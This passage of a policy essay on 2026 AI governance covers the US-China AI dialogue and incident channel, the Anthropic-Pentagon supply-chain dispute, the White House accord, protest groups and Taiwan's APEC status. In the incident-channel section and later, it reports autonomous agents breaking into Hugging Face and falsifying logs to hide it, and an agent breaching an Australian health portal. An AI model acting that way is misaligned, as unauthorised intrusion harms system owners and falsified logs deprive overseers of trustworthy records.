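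Responsibility had also moved from diplomats and security officials to trade negotiators. Bessent and He were in their eighth round of talks and had concessions to exchange, whereas the Geneva delegations had met only once. But under this arrangement, quarrels over tariffs can disrupt the AI dialogue. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the same two men will have to decide whether to go on discussing AI.

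### Two texts and two names

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Trump wrote beforehand that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that he claimed China agreed. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control.

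Each government then published its own list of results. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) came out late on the Friday night, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted its contents. In China, Liu's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) carried the eight agreed points that Xinhua had released. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI alongside the official English version of the Chinese one.

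| Point | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
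| Term for the technology | The two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |

The two governments' passages on the dialogue and the channel match almost word for word in English. Officials had probably agreed on the wording before each side inserted its own name for the technology. A joint communiqué would have forced them to choose one term or to print both with an explanation, as Belgrade and Pristina did with Kosovo's asterisk. With separate texts, each government answered only for its own. Trump could tell Americans that Xi had accepted his new term, and Beijing could leave the term out of its published list without contradicting him.

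When the question came up the next day, China's Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to the Indian newspaper Mint. The ministry added that the technology was still developing and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus. Mint noted that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi seemed to like the new name. A government can respect another's wording without adopting it, and an invitation to seek consensus implies that there is none yet. The statement works much like a without-prejudice clause, except that the disputed name is that of a technology rather than one of the parties.

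The dispute was easy to handle because little depended on the name. Trump had renamed AI because he disliked the word "artificial", and his officials use the new term for the same technology. But the name could matter later. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while the White House says only that its term covers "the applicable emerging technologies". If an ordinary AI agent caused damage abroad, a government that wanted to stay silent could therefore argue that this was no "SI incident".

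Two texts also leave no agreed version to consult in a dispute. This does little harm when the parties have promised only to talk. A pause would need exact limits on training and inspection rights that are just as exact, and any difference between the texts could give one side an excuse to keep training. Treaties often exist in two languages, but the negotiators compare the versions and each party signs both.

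### The incident channel

The two governments have agreed to create a direct channel and, according to Bessent in November, to use it to alert each other to serious incidents. They have published almost nothing else about it. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

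The main argument for a channel is that accidents can look like attacks. Tsinghua CISS warns that governments which already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that in July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. If they had broken into a Chinese network instead, Beijing would have had to work out whether an American company had lost control of its software or the American government had ordered an attack.

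Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first need to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within their existing AI safety institutions.

The experts VOA interviewed did not all describe the same threshold. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test if it crossed the border, but it might not meet Chan's.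 A low threshold would produce many alerts and reveal a good deal about each country's laboratories, while a high one might delay the first message until after the damage was done.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. The distinction is sensible, but a government receiving an alert may be unable to tell an accident from an attack, and a state that had launched an attack could report it as an accident. A government that sends an honest alert also admits that one of its country's companies has lost control of a system, and may reveal that company's weaknesses to a rival. For this reason, Triolo thought that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

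Mutual recognition ensures that there is someone with authority to call, but it removes none of these difficulties and does not make the message believable. The governments could begin by reporting minor incidents whose details the other side can check, so that each has some record of honesty before a serious alert arrives. They also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and could use those lines to send a warning if the AI channel is not ready.

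### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit that Taiwan's envoy also attended. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the AI dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release.

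The day after the meeting, Bessent instead told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day (Frudd's *Bessent* (2026)).

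The Chinese account is more general. Global Times (2026), relying on Xinhua, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The report does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

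These accounts are compatible, since a rule that AI must stay under human control would also cover weapons. But Xi had said much the same in Washington in September, so his words in Shenzhen are weak evidence of a new military commitment. In September both governments had published the same promise under different names, but this time only one of them reported the promise, so Beijing could later say that it had never accepted a limit on its armed forces.

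Even the American version is ambiguous. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of launching a "major military operation". The first phrase could require a person to approve every strike, while the second might let a commander start an operation and leave the rest to machines. Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the looser reading. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. He told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

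It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. VOA had expected it around or during the Shenzhen summit, but neither AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview nor Global Times' account of the presidents' meeting mentions one. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, a body for negotiating tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two governments can evidently convene and publicise a new body when they want to. They may have discussed AI privately in Shenzhen, and the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

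### Whether two powers are enough to begin

The argument for starting with Washington and Beijing is largely that computing power is concentrated in the two countries, so limits agreed between them would cover most frontier training. Trump told reporters in November that no other country was close to the two in AI.

That concentration also makes each of them reluctant to accept limits. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China would thus have reason to fear that a pause would keep it in second place, while the United States would fear losing its lead if China cheated. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States "must stay ahead", and he called Chinese models dangerous. McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship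 would allow.

Talks between two governments can also start sooner, though they are less certain to continue. The US and China held the first session of their new dialogue about four months after the Beijing summit, while the UN Global Dialogue first met more than ten months after the resolution that created it. But the talks that Biden and Xi arranged stopped after one meeting, and no rule required either government to reconvene them. The UN Dialogue has to meet every year, whatever the state of relations between its two most powerful members.

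On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi received Trump as planned. Contact can evidently continue under this kind of pressure, as it did after the accusations of theft in May.

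Bessent maintained that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and a government can restrict a rival's chips and still warn it about an accident. But it would be much harder to ask the rival to pause training frontier models while cutting off the means to train them. Beijing could reasonably suspect that the pause was another way to hold it back. Neither text from September mentions a pause. Trump did want to leave the technology exactly where it is, but by that he meant leaving it unregulated.

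The two sides have gone slightly further on testing, at least going by what Bessent said he expected. By exchanging best practices, each government would learn how the other examines its models without getting access to them. This is far less than shared testing, but it avoids the fear of espionage that makes outside access difficult. It could also show whether the two countries look for the same dangers.

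The main objection to a dialogue between only two countries is that it leaves out the interests of others. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia, which is not part of the new channel and has no right to a warning through it. China's warning to the Security Council about a "club of wealthy nations" applies equally to a two-country dialogue. Beijing responds by calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance while still wanting the UN at the centre, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

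Washington is unlikely to follow that pathway to the UN. Frudd reports that after Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But according to VOA, he has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The remarks are consistent if he accepts rules agreed with Xi but not rules set by a wider body. In that case, a two-power agreement could grow stronger without admitting other parties, and a treaty that the two led and others could join would depend on a change of policy in Washington.

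The incident channel would be the easiest part to open to other countries. A third government could receive warnings about incidents that affect its networks, and send warnings in return, without gaining a vote on how American or Chinese companies train their models. Australia could join on those terms without the need for a global regulator, and the United States and China would learn of accidents that neither could have seen alone.

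## AI companies, governments and protest groups

Chinese and American officials distrust each other, but each side accepts the other as its counterpart in talks on AI. Companies, governments and protest groups do not yet accept one another in this way. In 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went to court over whether a supplier may limit how a military uses its product. Protest groups deny that companies have any right to build frontier AI, or that governments have any right to let them.

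### A supplier's right to refuse

According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and that September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The Pentagon rejected those two as well. It maintained that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose and that private vendors could not dictate how, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

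The quarrel was over who decides, and each side had a fair point. A company can ordinarily choose what it sells and on what terms. But a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask for a contractor's approval, and in a democracy elected politicians are supposed to set the limits on the armed forces.

The government did more than change suppliers. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before the break, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. The company's Pentagon contract was worth up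 to $200 million, but Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were "illegal and baseless". She found that Anthropic's public criticism had been a "substantial motivating factor" and that the government had blacklisted the company without giving it a chance to reply. She wrote that the department remained free to buy AI from another supplier.

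The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the legal test is what the company does. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

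Together, the rulings keep Claude out of Defense Department work but not out of the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because other developers also build restrictions into their models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

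A Trump-aligned think tank has supported the Pentagon in court by citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). A company that expects opponents to use its warnings against it in a lawsuit has a reason to publish fewer of them. Fewer warnings would harm shared testing, which depends on developers disclosing what their models can do.

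### One text for both sides of a lawsuit

The two sides kept talking throughout. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump's order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House, which wanted wider access to the company's new Mythos model. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). In June Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an analysis relayed by Fudan University, links one of the memorandum's clauses to the Anthropic dispute and interprets it as an attempt to stop vendors from interrupting or changing a service on their own authority during national security missions.

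Judge Lin treated the continuing talks about Mythos as evidence against the government, a legal risk that contact between states seldom carries. The judge reasoned that officials who truly feared sabotage would be unlikely to discuss using the company's newest model for sensitive work. Ministries that are fighting a company in court may therefore hesitate to meet it, even when both would benefit.

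On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Amodei and Trump both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team will check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them, and an independent board committee will oversee the whole process. The companies will also meet regularly to develop common standards.

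None of these commitments concerns what the armed forces may do with a model, which is probably the main reason both sides could sign. Anthropic did not have to accept "all lawful uses", and the government did not have to lift the designation. The two sides also disagree about regulation, since Amodei has called for rules covering every American frontier company while the administration prefers not to interfere with growth. The accord says that "over time, it may make sense" to put its steps into law, which Amodei can read as a promise of regulation and Trump as a postponement.

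Because the accord is voluntary, Trump needed no vote in Congress and the companies accepted no penalties. Nobody had to agree on exact definitions, because no court will enforce the text. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

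The accord shows that a company and a government can make joint commitments during a serious conflict, provided the text avoids the subject of the conflict and binds nobody. It is weak evidence that they could agree on a pause, because a pause would have to be enforceable and would raise the question of who may tell a developer what to do with its models, which is what they were fighting over. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign even this text.

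### Company chiefs at the Security Council

On 23 September, six days before the accord, France convened a Security Council meeting on AI. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke. The Council's rules allow it to invite people it considers competent to supply information, so the executives came as expert witnesses. They had no vote and nothing to sign, much like the campaigners in Geneva.

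Altman told the UN Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments should shape them, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Amodei wanted governments to outlaw AI-assisted work on biological weapons, test models against shared standards, find better ways of checking that everyone complies, and report serious incidents to one another, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

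Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, replied that governments could not leave technology companies to protect the public. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and international cooperation. Two American companies had just asked for more international rules than their government would accept. Kratsios, for the United States, repeated his opposition to a global regulator and told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", The Business Times reports in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

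Kratsios's remark is also a fair argument for inviting companies, since they understand the technology best. But they have a commercial interest, so the talks also need someone who can contradict them. Companies often say that competition prevents any one of them from slowing down alone. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Amodei had promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no company can slow down alone.

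### Whether companies should help write the rules

The case for giving companies a seat is that they have knowledge and control that no other party has. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, observes that private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A treaty drafted without them would regulate decisions that its drafters could barely see. The Pentagon case shows what can happen when officials do not consult a company. Judge Lin found that the department had based its risk assessment on a "core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology works, which the company could easily have cleared up.

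The case against is that these companies are the ones to be regulated and answer to no electorate. They have strong reason to prefer rules that they already meet and that new competitors would struggle to meet. Chesterman adds that technology companies have increasingly accepted regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. He doubts that governments are well placed to resist the companies, because large parts of the economy now depend on their success.

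In tobacco control, governments settled the same question against the industry. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which came into force in 2005, has more than 180 parties. Article 5.3 obliges them to protect their public health policies on tobacco from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008 start from the principle that the industry's interests conflict fundamentally and irreconcilably with those of public health. Under the guidelines, governments should meet tobacco companies only as far as regulation strictly requires, and should do so openly. They should refuse partnerships and non-binding or unenforceable agreements with the industry, and keep its employees off their delegations to the treaty's conferences.

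The White House accord is the kind of agreement that the guidelines on Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention tell governments to refuse, and the framework that preceded it probably is too. An executive order of 2 June led to that framework, a voluntary system under which the government reviews frontier models. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies in early August to clarify the rules but kept them private, which annoyed smaller developers. A month later a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The United States signed the tobacco convention but never ratified it, so it has not accepted Article 5.3 even for tobacco.

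The comparison with tobacco has limits. Cigarettes can't be made safe to smoke, so a tobacco company can serve public health only by selling fewer of them. An AI company can have an interest in preventing accidents, because a model that breaks into other companies' networks is bad for its business as well as for the public. Health ministries can also study smoking without the industry's help, whereas an outside evaluator can't fully test an unreleased model unless its developer grants access. A rule that minimised contact with AI companies would therefore prevent shared testing.

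A version of Article 5.3 for AI could admit companies to some stages of the work and exclude them from others. Companies would give evidence, open their models to testers and comment publicly on drafts, and governments would publish records of every meeting. Company staff would leave before governments decided on thresholds or penalties, and would not sit in national delegations. Such a rule would not end lobbying, since tobacco companies have continued to lobby through business associations and friendly ministries. But it would give outsiders a published standard for judging a government's conduct, which neither the AI summits nor the White House process has done.

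### PauseAI and Stop AI

Protest groups object to the development of the most powerful AI systems as well as to the companies' influence over the rules. The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. It wants an international treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. It has national branches, including a separate American organisation, and campaigns lawfully through demonstrations, petitions and meetings with legislators. Activists in the San Francisco area founded Stop AI, a smaller group, in 2024. It wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most tasks. Its members have repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest.

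A forum that treated PauseAI and Stop AI as a single movement would misjudge both, because their different aims affect what each could negotiate. PauseAI's demand includes a condition for resuming work, so negotiators could bargain over details such as what proof of safety would be enough. Stop AI could welcome a pause as a step towards a ban, but it could not accept the restart that most governments and companies would expect at the end.

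PauseAI has had some success with legislators. It organised an open letter, signed by 60 British parliamentarians in August 2025, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises from the Seoul summit. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The letter is a good example of how a group without models or votes can hold a company to its commitments, provided the company made them publicly.

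Approaches to the companies have produced less. In early September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, calling on its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop the race to build ever more powerful AI. He ended it after 30 days. In London, Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind for about one week and Denys Sheremet for about two. They asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading developers agreed to do the same. None of the three won the commitment he sought, and neither company announced a meeting between its chief executive and the strikers.

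The London demand was mild, since it required nothing of Google DeepMind until its rivals acted. A company might still have refused on principle, because conceding to hunger strikers encourages others to try the same tactic. Greig and Keels found this fear of setting a precedent in governments facing rebels. An ordinary meeting before the hunger strike would have carried less of that risk.

San Francisco prosecutors charged members of Stop AI with misdemeanours over the blockades. The defendants planned to argue necessity, the defence that a person broke a minor law to prevent a much greater harm. In November 2025 an investigator for the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk in San Francisco and handed Altman a subpoena to testify. A subpoena can compel an executive to face his critics in court even when no one has arranged talks between them, but the jury decides only whether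 the defendants broke the law, not whether OpenAI should build its models.

Blocking a door is unlawful but not violent, and both groups reject violence. PauseAI also asks its volunteers to obey the law, while Stop AI defends breaking it peacefully. That same month, Stop AI said that one of its founders had assaulted another member and had made statements that led the group to fear he might seek a weapon to use against people at AI companies. It expelled him and warned the police and the companies. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices for a time.

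The group reported the danger itself, which is about as much as an organiser can do once a member abandons its principles, though a company could still cite the episode as a reason to refuse to meet any protesters. The episode also shows why a forum should set its admission rule in advance. A rule excluding anyone with a conviction for trespass would exclude much of Stop AI, but a rule excluding groups that use or endorse violence would not. Northern Ireland's negotiators had a much harder line to draw, because some of the parties there had ties to armed organisations.

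### The employees who were heard

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that the results could advance too fast for anyone to control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the text, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

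On 4 August a New Jersey congressman announced his support for the "Pacing the Frontier" petition and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026). In September the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to work together on pacing AI development (New York State Assembly, 2026). Altman said he had already talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

In 2025, a year before the employees' letter, the Future of Life Institute, an outside campaigning organisation, made a stronger demand. It called for a ban on superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus on its safety. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. That is over forty times as many people as signed the employees' letter, but the call achieved less, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic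 endorsed it.

Part of the explanation is that the employees asked for so little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not request a pause, only the ability to slow down if necessary. People who disagreed about whether AI should slow down could therefore sign the same statement, and a company could support it without changing its immediate plans. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, complained that phrases like "emerging risks" hid the danger. Thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and justified, since blunter language would have lost signatures.

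The employees also spoke about their own employers' work, with knowledge that outsiders lack. When the people who build a system say that they may lose control of it, a legislator can't easily dismiss them as ignorant or hostile to technology. Employees also have more leverage than hunger strikers, whom a company can wait out, because a senior employee such as a chief scientist is hard to replace.

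The timing also helped, because the letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres had led the cause until then, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. An employer that helps draft its employees' petition is unlikely to be surprised by its demands, so OpenAI's endorsement is weaker evidence of insiders' power than it first appears.

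An earlier letter suggests that being an insider is not enough. During the Pentagon dispute, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that both companies were then negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Those signatories had the same expertise and scarce skills as the ones in July, but their request would have cost their employers business, whereas the July letter asked the government to act and left the companies free to carry on.

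Being heard also does not guarantee a result. The White House accord, signed two months later, commits companies to controls and audits but contains no mechanism for slowing them down. The letter did make it respectable for a company to discuss a slowdown, which may help the protesters who asked for one first. A group like PauseAI could now hold OpenAI and Anthropic to their endorsements, as it tried to hold Google DeepMind to the Seoul commitments.

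### Whom each side speaks for

Despite the large number of signatures, the employees who signed may not represent even their own colleagues. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whose figures thezvi reproduces, compared the list with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter. A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Journalists can confirm where the named signatories work, but the public has to trust whoever ran the website about the anonymous ones.

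Chief executives have a clearer but narrow mandate. Amodei speaks for Anthropic because its board lets him, and since 19 November 2026 the company has also had public shareholders. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation to date, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Investors can read audited accounts and sue if the company misleads them. But they expect a return on their money, so their approval is weak evidence that the public accepts the risks. When Amodei tells the Security Council that AI could endanger humanity as a whole, he speaks as someone who knows the technology, but nobody has chosen him to decide how much danger humanity should bear.

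Protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI claim a wider constituency, with less evidence that they represent it. Both speak of risks to everyone, including people who have never heard of either group. They could publish audited membership figures, but these would be small compared with any national electorate. Opinion polls can show that many people want AI to slow down, but telling a pollster so does not appoint PauseAI to negotiate the terms, let alone endorse Stop AI's call for a permanent ban. The groups can fairly reply that the public did not appoint the companies either, and that companies impose their decisions on people while protest groups only make requests.

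Most existing checks do not test representation, just as the UN's letterhead rule did not in Geneva. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act goes further, requiring committees that advise the federal government to have balanced membership, open meetings and accessible records, with some exceptions. Private groups can ask a court to enforce it.

Three watchdog organisations are trying to do this over Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology that Musk helps to lead. On 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She has not yet ruled whether the panel broke the law. If the watchdogs win, the precedent could matter for AI, because Trump has said he is considering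 a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. A court could then consider whether critics of the industry had a fair share of the committee's seats. The law would probably not cover the meetings the accord's signatories hold among themselves to write common standards.

Even a court that enforced balance on a committee would judge the range of views on it, not how many people held them. That is probably the right test for a body that only advises. A forum can invite a company because it holds a model that others need to examine, and a protest group because it will raise objections that nobody else there has a reason to raise. Neither needs a popular mandate for that, and governments can check whether each party brings what it was invited for. The World Commission on Dams put builders and opponents on one panel on much the same basis. But if the body is to make binding decisions, somebody has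 to be accountable to the people bound by them, and neither companies nor protest groups can fill that role.

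## Taiwan: taking part without being recognised as a state

Unlike AI companies and protest groups, Taiwan has an elected government that answers to the people it would commit, but most organisations of states still exclude it. *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758 (XXVI)* (1971) recognised the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representative. It also expelled from the UN and all its related organisations "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", who had ruled from Taipei since losing the mainland in 1949.

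This exclusion matters for AI because an agreement to limit frontier training would probably have to track advanced chips, which are easiest to count at the factories that make them. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in a 2024 report that Taiwan had 69 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips (those below 10 nanometres) in 2022, and expected this share to fall to 47 per cent by 2032 as factories opened elsewhere. Taiwan's share is probably higher for AI chips, because Nvidia and most of its rivals depend on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, although TSMC now makes some chips in Arizona. A chip-tracking scheme run by a UN body that admits only member states and observers would exclude the government with authority over most of those factories.

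Other governments have needed Taiwan's cooperation on trade, fishing and nuclear material, and have obtained it without recognising Taiwan as a state. On fishing and nuclear material, Taiwan also accepted binding duties and let inspectors check whether it was meeting them.

### "Chinese Taipei" and the economies of APEC

APEC's founders avoided the question of statehood by calling the members economies. In a 1990 statement, kept in the British diplomatic file *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)* (FCO Hong Kong Department, 1991), its ministers described it as a "non-formal forum for consultations among high-level representatives of economies". This description allowed even Hong Kong, then a British colony, to belong.

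The ministers wanted China, Taiwan and Hong Kong to join, and decided to admit all three at the same time, which prevented China from joining first and then blocking the others. The FCO Hong Kong Department noted that Beijing proposed instead to join as a member, with Taiwan and Hong Kong as observers. South Korea, which was to chair the next ministerial meeting, had to find a compromise.

South Korea negotiated Taiwan's entry to APEC through proximity talks, in which a mediator carries messages between parties who will not meet. In August 1991 the delegations from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong sat in separate rooms of one Seoul hotel while Korean officials moved between them. A report in the FCO Hong Kong Department file describes two sticking points. The first was Taiwan's name. Taiwan had proposed several that implied sovereignty, and the Koreans suggested "Chinese Taipei", which Taiwan's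 athletes already used at the Olympic Games. The second was the rank of Taiwan's officials. China wanted no one from Taiwan's foreign ministry at APEC. Under the compromise, any official except the foreign minister or a deputy could lead Taiwan's delegation, and foreign ministry staff up to the rank of director-general could attend under their own titles. Both sides accepted shortly before Korea announced the result on 28 August.

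The declaration that ministers adopted in Seoul that November (APEC, 1991) lists "Chinese Taipei" under T, between Singapore and Thailand and away from the People's Republic of China. The name works partly because the two sides can understand it differently. Taipei translates "Chinese" as *Zhonghua*, which suggests a culture or a people, while officials in Beijing have often preferred *Zhongguo*, the name of the country.

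The two governments also signed different memoranda. According to a Taiwanese foreign ministry statement reported by Taiwan News, Taiwan's memorandum does not mention "one China", the principle that both sides of the Taiwan Strait belong to one country, and provides for participation on an equal basis. In the memorandum that China signed, the ministry says, APEC was merely "taking note of" the principle. Each government thus had a document it could defend at home, much as Washington and Beijing did in September 2026 with their two lists of results.

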